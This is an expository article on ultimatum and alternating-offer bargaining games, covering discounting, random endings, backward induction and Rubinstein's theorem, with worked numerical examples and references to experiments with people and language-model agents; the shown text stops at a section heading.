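# Ultimatum and alternating-offer bargaining: how discounting and random endings change the game, and what it shows about cooperation

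## The two bargaining games and the terms needed to compare them

Bargaining is how two or more parties settle the terms of a deal that they all prefer to no deal. If a seller would accept as little as 100 euros for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 140, both gain from a sale at any price in between, and the price determines how they split the 40 euros of gain. Economists model such situations as two people dividing a sum, called the pie. Each person receives a share if they agree on a division, and nothing if they never agree.

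For a long time, economists doubted that theory could predict who gets how much. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes the older view that the pie being divided and the players' wishes don't settle the outcome, which also depends on a vaguely defined "bargaining ability". One way to make a prediction possible is to specify a procedure that sets who may make an offer, when, and what follows a refusal. Bargaining then becomes a game in the mathematical sense, and theorists can work out what players with given aims would do. The ultimatum game and the alternating-offer game are two such procedures. In both, a round consists of one offer and the answer to it, but the games differ in what follows a refusal.

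### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game has a single round. One player, the proposer, suggests a split of the pie, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses it. If the responder accepts, they split the pie as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing. Both players know these rules and the size of the pie from the start.

Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 to divide, and Ana is the proposer. She offers Ben 30 and keeps 70 for herself. If Ben accepts, those are the payoffs. If he refuses, both get 0. He cannot ask for 35 instead, and she cannot make a better offer after he refuses.

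Harsanyi (1961), in *On the rationality postulates underlying the theory of cooperative games*, discussed games of this kind as bargaining in which one player can commit in advance to a demand, and reasoned that this player should demand as much as the rules allow. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, were the first to test the game in the laboratory. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall that Güth received 1,000 German marks at a workshop in September 1977 whose organizers offered money for experiments. Earlier bargaining experiments had usually let people talk freely face to face, so looks, trust or an old acquaintance could affect the result. Güth wanted the simplest strategic situation he could find, with as little of this influence as possible. Proposers in the experiment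 offered 37 percent of the pie on average, as Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, a set of lecture slides. This is far more than the theory below predicts.

### The alternating-offer game

In the alternating-offer game, a player who refuses an offer makes the next one in a new round. Ingolf Ståhl analyzed this game in *Bargaining Theory* (1972), mostly with a limited number of rounds. Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) allowed unlimited rounds, so the players could in principle refuse each other's offers forever.

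Ana again opens with 70 for herself and 30 for Ben. Ben refuses, and in round 2 he proposes 45 for Ana and 55 for himself. Ana refuses, and in round 3 she proposes 55 for herself and 45 for Ben, which he accepts. Only this last offer counts. Binmore and colleagues stress that players are not bound by their earlier offers, so in round 3 Ana could have gone back to 70 and 30, or asked for 80.

Güth noticed an oddity in the alternating-offer game before he ran any experiment. Theorists justified the game by pointing to the step-by-step concessions of real haggling, like those Ana and Ben just made. Yet Güth and Kocher observe that the solutions of these models predict agreement on the very first offer, because delay destroys value. In theory, fully informed, selfish players should avoid an exchange like Ana and Ben's.

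### Horizon, discount factor and ending probability

Ben turned down 30 in round 1 and ended with 45 in round 3. Whether that was a good decision depends on how many rounds there are, how much value his share loses with each round of waiting, and how likely the game is to end before he reaches a deal.

The horizon is the largest number of rounds that the rules allow. An ultimatum game has a horizon of one. With a known horizon of four, Ana offers in rounds 1 and 3 and Ben in rounds 2 and 4, so both know from the start that Ben will make the last offer. The horizon may also be unlimited, as in Rubinstein's game, or limited but unknown to the players. *GLEE* (2024), a collection of economic games for testing language models, includes some bargaining games in which the players know the horizon and others in which they do not.

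Writers sometimes use the name of one game for the other. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models over several turns of conversation, uses "Ultimatum Game" for a game in which the responder may make a counteroffer and the players take turns for a fixed number of rounds. By the usual definition, that is an alternating-offer game with a known horizon.

The discount factor, written δ (and γ in many papers on AI), is the fraction of its value that a deal keeps for each round of delay. With δ = 0.9, a share of 50 is worth 50 in round 1, 45 in round 2 and 40.5 in round 3. In general, a share *x* obtained in round *t* is worth δ^(*t*−1) × *x*. The factor may describe a player's impatience or a pie that really shrinks, and most laboratory experiments use a shrinking pie. Players can have different discount factors. If Ben's is 0.9, his 45 in round 3 is worth 36.45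 to him, so he was right to refuse the first offer of 30. If it is 0.8, the 45 is worth only 28.8, and he would have done better to accept.

The ending probability, ε, is the chance that the game stops without a deal after an offer is refused. Binmore and colleagues describe players who do not mind waiting but know that any offer they refuse may be the last. In the simplest version, both get nothing if the game stops this way. With ε = 0.1, Ben has a 90 percent chance of reaching round 2 when he refuses Ana's offer of 30, and the two have an 81 percent chance of reaching round 3 if they keep refusing. If they never agreed, the game would last ten rounds on average, but neither could know in advance which round would be the last.

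A single game can have a maximum number of rounds, an ending probability (ε) and a discount factor (δ). *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which tests trained programs on a negotiation over several kinds of goods, defines each version of its game by these three numbers. The ending probability and discount factor combine into an effective discount factor, δ × (1 − ε), which is the expected fraction of a deal's value that survives one more round. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 it is 0.81, so a possible deal worth 50 in the next round is worth 40.5 now on average. A player who dislikes risk may not treat discounting and random endings alike, because discounting reduces the value of every late deal by a known amount, while a random ending either leaves it unchanged or reduces it to zero.

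### Solving the one-round game

Theorists predict play by looking for an equilibrium. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player would do in every possible situation, including those that never come up. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Güth and Kocher point out that in the ultimatum game, every possible division of the pie is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ben plans to refuse anything below 40 and Ana plans to offer exactly 40. Ana cannot gain by changing her plan, since a lower offer brings her nothing and a higher one leaves her with less. Ben cannot gain either, since he already accepts 40 and would get nothing by refusing it. The same reasoning works if his limit and her offer are both 10, or both 90.

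Ben's threat is weak because a player who cares only about money would not carry it out. If Ana ignores his limit and offers 20, his plan requires him to reject the 20 and get nothing. The German economist Reinhard Selten therefore proposed a stricter test. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player gains by deviating at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out plans that rest on empty threats. The same reasoning applies to a bazaar trader who announces a "last offer". According to Binmore and colleagues, the other side can dismiss the announcement as bombast unless the trader would be better off walking away.

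Backward induction is the usual method for finding such an equilibrium. One works out the best choice at the last move of the game, then works back one move at a time, taking the later choices as given. The ultimatum game has only two moves, and the last is Ben's. Accepting an offer of *y* brings him *y* and refusing brings him 0, so he accepts whenever *y* is above zero. Zamir, a game theorist, notes that this requires only that a person prefer any amount of money to none. Ana, who moves first, foresees his answer and has no reason to offer more than the smallest amount he will take. If they are dividing 100 in whole units, she offers 1 and keeps 99.

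If Ana offers exactly zero, Ben gets nothing whether he accepts or refuses. With whole units there are therefore two solutions, one in which he accepts zero and Ana keeps 100, and one in which he refuses zero and Ana offers him 1. If the pie can be divided without limit, only the first remains. If Ben refused zero but accepted anything above it, Ana would have no best offer, because she could always gain by halving it. Osborne (2018), in the university lecture course *ECO2030*, therefore gives the solution as a proposer who demands everything and a responder who accepts every offer. In both versions, the proposer gets all or nearly all of the pie.

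Backward induction needs a last move to start from, and an alternating-offer game with an unlimited horizon has none. Rubinstein used a different argument to prove that such a game can still have a single subgame-perfect equilibrium when players lose something by waiting.

### What "cooperation" can mean

John Nash, whose 1950 paper founded modern bargaining theory, defined a bargaining situation as one in which two people have "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". The players share an interest in collaborating, but their interests conflict over how to do it. Ana and Ben, for example, both want a deal, but each wants the larger share. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive situation, to distinguish it from pure conflict, as in chess, and from pure coordination, as when two friends who have lost each other in a crowd try to pick the same meeting place.

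In ordinary usage, a cooperative bargainer might be one who reaches a deal at all, reaches it before the pie has lost value, or divides the pie evenly. *GLEE* distinguishes some of these meanings by recording the round in which a game ended and the first player's share, and by scoring efficiency and fairness separately. The word also has a technical use in game theory, where cooperative models leave out the bargaining procedure and noncooperative models include it, but neither label describes how friendly the players are.

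Separating these senses matters because a game can rate well in one and badly in another. A deal of 99 to 1 in the first round preserves the whole pie, but few people would call it fair. If δ is 0.9, a deal of 50 to 50 in the sixth round is even, but 41 percent of the value is gone by then. A responder who rejects 20 out of 100 in an ultimatum game because the split is unfair destroys the entire pie. When the pie is a set of objects, value can be lost without any delay. If Ana values a book at 10 and a ball at 2, and Ben values them the other way round, then giving Ana the ball and Ben the book is quick and even, but leaves each of them with 2 when both could have had 10.

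A cooperative outcome also does not show that the players have cooperative motives. In the one-round solution, Ben is selfish and accepts every positive offer at once, so no deal is lost or delayed. A proposer who looks generous may be selfish too. Suppose Ana cares only about money but is unsure what Ben will accept. She guesses that he would accept 10 half of the time and 40 in 95 cases out of 100. Offering 10 earns her 45 on average (half of 90), and offering 40 earns her 57 (95 percent of 60), so she offers 40.

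Refusals are more informative about motives. Güth and Kocher compare the ultimatum game with social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if neither does. A player who gives up an advantage in a social dilemma may want the total to be larger. A responder who refuses a positive offer lowers both his own payoff and the total, so neither greed nor concern for the total can explain the refusal. Perhaps he dislikes unequal shares or is angry at the proposer. We can judge whether someone's bargaining shows goodwill only if we know what a purely selfish player would do under the same rules.

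The ultimatum game leaves little room for such a reading because each player acts only once. The alternating-offer game seems to leave much more, since players can make concessions, be patient, and choose between settling now and holding out. But delay must have some consequence for the players, or the game is little more than an ultimatum game with extra rounds before it. The economist John Cross remarked in 1969, as quoted by Binmore and colleagues, that if it did not matter to the parties when they agreed, it would not matter whether they agreed at all.

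## Why a known last round and free waiting leave only an ultimatum

We can use backward induction to put Cross's remark into numbers. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns proposing how to divide a pie of 1, with Ana going first. Both know the maximum number of rounds. They have the same discount factor δ, each cares only about their own money, and they can divide the pie as finely as they like. Ana's share then depends only on δ and the maximum number of rounds, and we can find it by solving the one-round game and then adding one round at a time.

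### One, two and three rounds

With one round, this is the ultimatum game, and Ana keeps the whole pie.

With two rounds, Ben makes the last offer. If he refuses in round 1, he can give Ana an ultimatum in round 2 and take everything, which is worth δ to him in round 1. He therefore refuses any share below δ. Ana gets nothing if the game goes on, whatever her own discount factor, so she offers him exactly δ and keeps 1 − δ. With δ = 0.9 and a pie of 100, she offers 90 and keeps 10. An offer of exactly δ leaves Ben indifferent, but Osborne shows that he must accept it in equilibrium, for the same reason that he must accept zero in the ultimatum game.

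With three rounds, Ana again makes the last offer. She would take the whole pie in round 3, which is worth δ to her in round 2, so Ben must offer her δ in round 2 and can keep 1 − δ. This is worth δ(1 − δ) to him in round 1, so Ana offers him that and keeps 1 − δ + δ². With δ = 0.9 and a pie of 100, Ben gets 9 and Ana 91. Adding the third round raises her share from 10 to 91.

### Any number of rounds

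Every further round repeats this step. If Ben refuses Ana's first offer in a game of *N* rounds, what remains is a game of *N* − 1 rounds in which he goes first. He can expect the first proposer's share of that shorter game, one round later. Ana must offer him what this is worth now, and she keeps the rest. If *x*(*N*) is the first proposer's share in a game of *N* rounds, then

*x*(*N*) = 1 − δ × *x*(*N* − 1), with *x*(1) = 1.

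This rule leaves one share unchanged, namely 1/(1 + δ), and each added round multiplies the distance from that share by −δ. The one-round share of 1 starts out δ/(1 + δ) above it. The solution is therefore

*x*(*N*) = (1 − (−δ)^*N*) / (1 + δ).

The University of Waterloo's *Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)*, a short teaching note, gives the same share for odd horizons as the sum 1 − δ + δ² − … + δ^(*N*−1). The terms alternate in sign, so the first proposer's share falls and rises in turn as rounds are added. Going from *N* to *N* + 1 rounds changes it by exactly δ^*N*.

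The table gives the first proposer's share of a pie of 100, rounded to whole numbers.

| Discount factor | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 11 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| δ = 0.98 | 100 | 2 | 98 | 4 | 96 | 9 | 91 |
| δ = 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 91 | 18 | 84 | 34 | 69 |
| δ = 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 63 | 69 | 67 | 67 |
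| δ = 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

### Free waiting

If δ is 1, a deal in the last round is worth as much as a deal today, so the player who makes the last offer takes the whole pie. That player is Ana, the first proposer, when the number of rounds is odd, and Ben when it is even. Ozdaglar (2005) calls this the last mover's advantage in *Game Theory*, a set of MIT lecture notes.

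Offers before the last round give neither player any bargaining power. Suppose Ana makes the first offer in a 20-round game, so Ben makes the last. If Ana opens with an even split, or even offers Ben 99, he refuses because he can get all 100 by waiting. If Ben offers Ana 20 in round 8, she accepts, and he loses 20 he could have kept by waiting.

Equilibrium also doesn't determine when the players agree. Osborne finds that in the two-round game without discounting, Ana may offer anything in round 1, while Ben may refuse every offer or only those of less than the whole pie. All these combinations are subgame-perfect equilibria in which Ana gets 0 and Ben gets 1, but the players agree in round 1 in some and in round 2 in others. In longer games the deal can come in any round for the same reason.

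An observer can therefore learn little about two players' goodwill from how quickly they settle such a game. The total is the same whether they agree in the first round or the last, so even players who wanted the largest possible total would have no reason to hurry.

With δ = 0, the pie is worthless after round 1, so Ana's opening offer is an ultimatum, however many rounds the rules allow. Complete patience also reduces the game to a single offer, the one in the last round. If the number of rounds is even, Ben makes that last offer, so going from complete patience to complete impatience transfers the whole pie from him to Ana.

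### A little discounting over a short horizon

A small loss from delay barely helps Ben over a few rounds. With δ = 0.98, Ana still gets 98 percent of the pie in a three-round game and 96 percent in a five-round game. Ben gains only because Ana wants to avoid waiting. When he makes an offer, he can keep what she would lose by holding out for one more round, which is about 2 percent of the pie. In a five-round game he makes offers in rounds 2 and 4, which together bring him slightly less than 4 percent.

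Heavier discounting shrinks the last mover's advantage, but ten rounds are too few to remove it when δ is 0.9. The first proposer gets 34 percent of the pie with ten rounds and 69 percent with eleven. Adding a round changes this share by less than 10 percentage points only when the game already has at least 22 rounds at δ = 0.9, or at least 114 at δ = 0.98.

When δ is close to 1, the split depends on how much value the players would lose by waiting until the deadline, and hardly at all on how many offers they could make before it. Suppose Ana and Ben can exchange one offer a minute for a year, and a year's delay would lose them 10 percent of the value in interest. That allows more than half a million offers, yet about 90 percent of the value would remain in the last round. If Ben makes the last offer, Ana gets only about 5 percent.

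This swing between odd and even horizons makes bargaining agents awkward to program. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent that computes its share by backward induction, then adjusts it toward the share for an unlimited horizon, which does not swing. The backward-induction result gets most of the weight only when the deadline is near.

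### Unequal patience

The same method works when the players differ in patience. Suppose the pie is 100, the game lasts at most three rounds, and the discount factors are 0.6 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben.

In round 3 Ana would take all 100. That is worth 60 to her in round 2, so Ben would offer her 60 then and keep 40. Getting 40 in round 2 is worth 16 to him in round 1, so Ana opens by offering him 16. He accepts, and she keeps 84.

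If the first proposer's discount factor is δ₁ and the other player's is δ₂, the first proposer's share in a three-round game is 1 − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂. Ben's impatience lowers the value of his round-2 share, and Ana's patience limits what he could keep in that round. If they swapped discount factors, Ben could keep 60 in round 2, which would be worth 36 to him in round 1, so Ana would have to offer him 36 and would keep 64.

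Ozdaglar also gives the shares for longer games. Adding one round to a game of 2*k* rounds gives the first proposer the last offer and raises that player's share by (δ₁δ₂)^*k*. In this example the third round adds 24 points to Ana's share, but a fifth would add fewer than 6. With such heavy discounting, the last round soon has little effect, and Ana's share settles near 79 as the game gets longer. Experimenters have used the three-round version with people and with language models, partly because its prediction of 16 is so far from an even split.

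### Who makes the last offer that counts

When delay reduces the payoffs little or not at all, the most important rule is who makes the last offer that the other side can still accept. Readers can easily misidentify this player because some researchers count an offer and the answer to it as separate turns.

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, count this way on their platform for testing language models. Their classical ultimatum game has two turns, one for the offer and one for the answer. They then add a third turn, so player 2 may answer player 1's offer with a counteroffer, which player 1 can only accept or refuse. By the count used here, this game has two rounds. Player 1 speaks both first and last, but player 2 issues the ultimatum. If the players are splitting 10 units and care only about money, player 2 should keep 9 and player 1 should accept 1.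 Player 1's opening offer doesn't change this split.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (*Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, 2018) ran into this problem while training programs to divide a pool of items. They first allowed exactly ten turns, with agent A moving on odd turns and agent B on even ones. B could propose something on turn 10, but A would have no turn left to accept it, so the last useful offer was A's, on turn 9. The researchers noted that A could wait until then and make a lopsided offer that B had to accept. To remove this advantage, they drew the limit for each game at random, between 4 and 10 turns.

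If each of ten rounds includes its own answer, Ben makes the last offer. If the players instead have ten turns, each either an offer or an answer to the previous one, Ana makes it. When waiting is free, this difference decides who gets the whole pie, and it can depend on a single line in a prompt. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, the trained player is instructed that on its final turn it may accept or refuse but may not make a counterproposal. If that turn is also the last of the game, the other player makes the last offer.

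### What happens when the players care about fairness

When waiting is free, the early rounds don't matter, and when the players are selfish, the last proposer gets the whole pie. The first claim can still hold if the players aren't selfish.

Suppose both players know that Ben will refuse any share below 30. With three rounds and δ = 1, Ana can count on 70 in round 3. She therefore refuses anything less in round 2, so Ben has no reason to expect more than 30 by holding out in round 1. The game still reduces to an ultimatum game, but with a minimum for the responder. If both players were known to refuse anything below half, the split would be 50 to 50 regardless of the number of rounds or who made the last offer.

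People behave as if such a minimum exists. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, used the three-round game with discount factors of 0.6 and 0.4. Of the 390 opening offers people made, one was the predicted 16, one was lower, and the other 388 were higher. These offers do not show whether the proposers were fair-minded or afraid of a refusal.

Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, learned a similar lesson when they built a rule-based agent for a competition based on *GLEE*. When the number of rounds is even, backward induction can assign the first proposer less than 40 percent, and an early version of their agent opened these games by asking for less than half. After studying 77,467 earlier games, they called this their largest design error, because past players had mostly settled near an even split. The competition ranks a payoff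 against what others earned in the same position, so the agent lost ground by conceding as much as backward induction prescribed. Past players may have cared about fairness, or they may not have worked backward from the deadline.

### What happens when the players lack information

The calculation also assumes that Ana knows how Ben will answer her last offer. If she is unsure, she may offer far more than the minimum, as in the earlier example where she chose 40 over 10. Early rounds can then matter even when waiting is free, because Ben's refusals can change her guess. If a selfish Ben turns down 10 in round 1, Ana may conclude that he would turn it down in the last round too.

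In some bargaining models, one side may be obstinate, meaning that it accepts only certain offers whatever the consequences. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) cites a model of such bargaining with a deadline by Fanning (2016), in which deals cluster at the start and just before the end. This fits real negotiations better than immediate agreement does. For example, lawyers describe cases that settle just before trial as settling "on the courthouse steps".

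Wittbrodt drops the assumption that both players know which round it is. In his basic model, one player makes all the offers, and the responder can't tell the rounds apart or remember earlier ones. He is modeling organizations such as a prosecutor's office, where different lawyers handle successive stages of a case. The proposer can offer the responder either a greedy quarter of the pie or a fair half. If the responder knew the round, then by backward induction the proposer would make the greedy offer and the responder would accept it immediately. But a responder who doesn't know it is the last round may reasonably refuse a greedy offer in the hope of a fair one later.

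If the players are patient enough, this game has three equilibria. In one, the proposer always makes the greedy offer and the responder always accepts. In another, the proposer always makes the fair offer because the responder would refuse a greedy one. In the third, the proposer makes greedy offers until the last round and then sometimes makes a fair one, while the responder accepts each greedy offer with probability 2/3. In the last round, a greedy offer then earns the proposer 2/3 of 3/4 on average, which is 1/2, the same as a fair offer. The first offer therefore fails a third of the time, and sometimes the players never agree. A more patient responder loses less by waiting, so a smaller chance of a fair offer in the last round is enough to keep him holding out, and more games end with nothing.

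A player may also discover a last round that the rules conceal. *Game-Theoretic Solvers* reports that play in *GLEE* games with a hidden horizon stopped around round 99 or 100. Its agent switches to a cautious mode near that point and accepts any positive offer at the last chance. But a player who has found the limit cannot be sure that the opponent has found it too, and the full backward argument depends on that certainty.

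### What happens when money has a smallest unit

The formula lets players trade amounts as small as they like. Real money has a smallest unit, which makes the last mover's advantage stronger. *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit* (van Damme, Selten and Winter, 1989) studies games in which waiting one round costs a player less than the smallest coin.

Suppose Ana and Ben divide a pie of 100 in whole units over at most 1,000 rounds, with δ = 0.995 and Ben making the last offer. Ben gets at least 99 in the last round. In round 999, waiting for that 99 is worth about 98.5 to him, so he refuses 98 and Ana must offer him at least 99. In round 998 Ben makes the offer and needs to leave Ana at most 1. The same reasoning applies back to round 1, so Ana never gets more than 1. If the pie were perfectly divisible, she could keep a fraction of a unit each time Ben wanted to avoid a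 wait, and over the 1,000 rounds those fractions would add up to a share of about 50.

Van Damme and colleagues add that having a smallest unit of money can also delay a deal. In one equilibrium, Ana demands everything in the second-to-last round, Ben refuses, and he then leaves her one unit in the last round. She doesn't demand less because Ben would still refuse and then leave her nothing.

Researchers dispute whether this matters outside the model. Binmore and colleagues discuss a similar effect in games without a last round, where a smallest unit of money can make every split an equilibrium. They judge that it will seldom matter, because people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than discount factors. Van Damme and colleagues in effect reply that a theory should treat the smallest unit and the discounting per round alike, since both are small. They consider two people bargaining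 over $50,000 at an interest rate of 10 percent a year, with one minute per round. A minute's interest on the whole sum is slightly less than one cent, so a model that includes the interest but ignores the one-cent unit leaves out the larger amount.

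## How discounting and random ending reward early agreement

When both players know which round is last, the proposer in that round has an advantage. Rubinstein studied the game without a last round. Ana and Ben again take turns proposing how to divide a pie of 1, but they may refuse each other's offers forever, and if they never agree, both get nothing. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by δ₁ for Ana and δ₂ for Ben, where both fractions are below 1.

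### Rubinstein's theorem

Rubinstein proved that this game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Ana, who proposes first, asks for a share of

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

and Ben accepts immediately. If both have the same discount factor δ, her share simplifies to 1/(1 + δ), and his is δ/(1 + δ).

Suppose Ana proposes first, and her discount factor is 0.9 while Ben's is 0.8. Ana then gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714, and Ben gets 0.286. Ana asks for 0.714 whenever she proposes, and Ben asks for 0.357 whenever he does. Ana accepts any share of at least 0.643, because refusing and getting 0.714 a round later is worth 0.9 × 0.714 to her now. For the same reason, Ben accepts any share of at least 0.286, which is 0.8 × 0.357. Each player offers the other exactly this minimum.

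Neither player can do better. If Ana asked for more than 0.714, Ben would refuse and offer her 0.643 in round 2, which is worth only 0.579 to her in round 1. If she asked for less, she would give Ben more than he needs to accept.

As in the ultimatum game, Nash equilibrium alone rules out almost no outcomes. In the lecture notes *Binding Agreements I*, Ray (2006) constructs a Nash equilibrium for every possible split, in which each player refuses anything below a fixed share. These threats to refuse fail the stricter test. If Ben expects 0.6 in the next round, which is worth 0.48 to him now, he would accept 0.5 today even though he had planned to refuse it.

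### Why there is only one equilibrium

Backward induction can't prove the theorem, because the game has no last move to start from. Ståhl had dealt with some unlimited horizons by assuming that at some point one player would rather yield than continue, whatever happened next. Binmore and colleagues call this point a "last interesting period", from which backward induction can start, but Rubinstein's players never reach one.

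His own proof is difficult, as the economist Rasmusen (2001) remarks in his reading notes. Most textbooks and lecture notes use a shorter argument from Shaked and Sutton's *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1984), a paper about a firm that can, with some friction, replace the workers it is bargaining with. The argument works because after two refusals, Ana faces the same game as at the start. The payoffs from every deal have shrunk by the same proportion, so her choices are the same.

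Let M_A and m_A be the most and the least that Ana can get in any equilibrium of the game in which she proposes first. Let M_B and m_B be the same amounts for Ben in the game in which he proposes first. The proof bounds these four numbers.

If Ben refuses Ana's first offer, he becomes the first proposer of a new game and gets at most M_B, one round late. He must therefore accept any offer above δ₂M_B, so Ana can always secure practically all of the rest:

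m_A ≥ 1 − δ₂M_B.

Now suppose that Ben proposes first. Ana can refuse his offer and get at least m_A a round later, so any equilibrium must give her at least δ₁m_A. The two payoffs can never add up to more than 1, which limits Ben:

M_B ≤ 1 − δ₁m_A.

Putting this limit into the first inequality gives m_A ≥ 1 − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂m_A, and hence

m_A ≥ (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

Repeating the two steps with best and worst exchanged shows that M_A, Ana's best equilibrium payoff, is at most the same number. Her worst is therefore at least as large as her best, so the two are equal. The strategies described above give her this payoff, so an equilibrium exists.

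The deal must also be immediate. Ana gets her share of the pie, and Ben gets at least δ₂ times what he would get as first proposer, which equals the rest of the pie. Any delay would leave less than the whole pie to divide, so they could not both get these payoffs.

In this example, the discount factors are 0.9 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben. Ben can get at most 1 when he proposes first, so Ana can be sure of 0.2 when she proposes first. This means Ben can get at most 0.82, so Ana can be sure of 0.344. The upper limit on her share falls in the same way, from 1 to 0.92 and then to 0.862. Each pass reduces the gap between the limits to 72 percent of its previous size, and after ten passes it is less than 4 percentage points.

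These limits are also the solutions of games with a known last round. Ana gets 0.2 in a game of two rounds, 0.92 with three, 0.344 with four and 0.862 with five. Binmore and colleagues give a geometric version of this result that also covers other ways a pie can shrink. When the unlimited game has only one equilibrium outcome, the outcomes of finite games approach it as the number of rounds grows.

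### What the theorem assumes

Rubinstein's theorem covers more than constant discounting. As Binmore and colleagues list his conditions, players must prefer more pie to less and sooner to later, and must compare a deal now with a deal next round in the same way in every round. He also assumed that a player who gets more of the pie needs more compensation for a delay. In another variant, each player loses a fixed amount, instead of a fraction, for each round of delay. The first proposer gets the whole pie if they lose less per round than the other player, but if they lose more, they get only an amount equal to the other player's loss per round. If the two lose the same amount, the game has many equilibria, and when that amount is at most a third of the pie, some of them involve delay.

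The theorem allows players' strategies to depend on past offers. Suppose Ana has demanded more than her equilibrium share in every earlier round. In many real negotiations, Ben might conclude that she is stubborn and lower his expectations. In Rubinstein's equilibrium he does not, because he knows her preferences and can see that she would gain by returning to her usual offer. Binmore and colleagues point out that restricting the analysis to strategies that ignore history would build Ben's unchanged expectations into the model, which they think would be hard to justify. Shaked and Sutton's bounds make the restriction unnecessary because they hold for all strategies.

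The theorem holds only for two players. Binmore and colleagues report an example by Shaked in which three players take turns and every split is an equilibrium outcome once δ is at least one half. A third player makes it possible to reward someone for refusing an unwelcome proposal by giving them most or all of the pie in the next round, which is enough to deter almost any change from the expected split.

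### Patience as bargaining power

Ana has to offer Ben exactly what waiting is worth to him. If he doesn't care about the future (δ₂ = 0), waiting is worth nothing to him and Ana keeps the whole pie. As his discount factor approaches 1 while hers stays fixed, her share falls toward zero.

Ana's patience matters because it limits what Ben could get by refusing. In the example with δ₂ = 0.8, she would get only 0.2 if she had no patience, since Ben could refuse and offer her nothing in round 2. With δ₁ = 0.9 she would turn down that offer, and Ben knows this. Her willingness to wait raises her share by 0.51 of the pie, even though they agree in round 1.

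Making the first offer is also an advantage, but often a smaller one. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2020), in *Bargaining and Time Preferences*, attribute it to the player who answers an offer being the one who loses from delay. If Ana and Ben both have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526 and the other gets 0.474. If Ben's discount factor is 0.8 instead, Ana gets 0.71 if she goes first and 0.64 if Ben does, so being more patient is worth more to her than going first.

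The first proposer's advantage disappears as the time between offers approaches zero. Waiting one round then barely reduces the value of a player's share, but the ratio of the players' discount rates still affects the split. If Ana discounts the future at 5 percent a year and Ben at 10 percent, her share approaches 10/(5 + 10), or two thirds, whichever of them proposes first. Binmore and colleagues note that short rounds also answer an objection to the model. A player who has just refused an offer would want to make a counteroffer immediately, and it is unclear why they should have to wait a full round.

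Waiting makes any share worth less to both players, but in equilibrium this loss is only a threat, because they agree in round 1. If Ana mistakenly asks for too much in the 0.9 and 0.8 example, Ben refuses and they settle in round 2. Seen from round 1, this deal is worth 0.579 to Ana and 0.286 to Ben, a total of 0.864 instead of 1. Ben is exactly as well off as in equilibrium, so Ana bears the whole loss. A proposer therefore has a selfish reason to find out what the other side will accept before making an offer.

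### Free waiting without a last round

The theorem no longer applies when δ = 1. The formula for Ana's share becomes zero divided by zero, and Shaked and Sutton's inequalities reduce to m_A ≥ m_A.

Almost any split can then be an equilibrium outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben both always propose 80 for Ana and 20 for Ben, and each refuses anything less than their share. If Ana offers Ben 15, he refuses, because 20 next round is worth as much to him as 20 now. If Ben asks for 25, Ana refuses and waits for her 80. Neither can gain by deviating at any point, so the plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same argument works for a split of 50 and 50, or 99 and 1.

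The players may also never agree. Suppose both demand the whole pie in every round and refuse every offer. If Ana ever offers Ben something, he takes this as a sign that she will give him everything, so he refuses and waits for the whole pie. From then on both expect that split, which is itself an equilibrium. Ana therefore gains nothing by conceding, and neither does Ben.

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove both results for a game in which only one player makes offers, and the same reasoning applies to alternating offers. That player gets no extra bargaining power from being the only proposer when the number of rounds is unlimited.

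In equilibrium, two selfish players in such a game may therefore agree immediately on an even split, agree immediately on an uneven one, or argue forever.

### Why a little impatience leads to an even split

The game has a single equilibrium outcome as long as the discount factor δ is even slightly below 1. When both players have the same δ, the first proposer's share is 0.667 at δ = 0.5, 0.526 at δ = 0.9 and 0.5025 at δ = 0.99. The split approaches even as δ approaches 1.

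To see why other splits fail, suppose that δ is 0.99 and that Ana and Ben expect to settle on 80 for her and 20 for him in a distant round when she proposes. One round earlier, Ben needs to offer Ana only 79.2, because that is what 80 a round later is worth to her, and he keeps 20.8. One round before that, Ana must offer him 99 percent of 20.8, about 20.6, and she keeps 79.4.

Her share has dropped because the player with the larger share loses more from a one-round delay. Ana would lose 0.8 by waiting for her 80, while Ben would lose only 0.2 by waiting for his 20. As we work back further, her share keeps falling until the split is nearly even and both would lose about the same by waiting. About 340 rounds before the expected deal, her share as proposer is within 1 point of 50.25. So what the players expect in the distant future has almost no effect on what they should do now.

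This works only if the smallest unit of money is worth less than what a player loses by waiting a round. Binmore and colleagues note that when a dollar is divided in whole cents, every split is again an equilibrium outcome once δ is above 0.99.

### Adding a chance that the game ends

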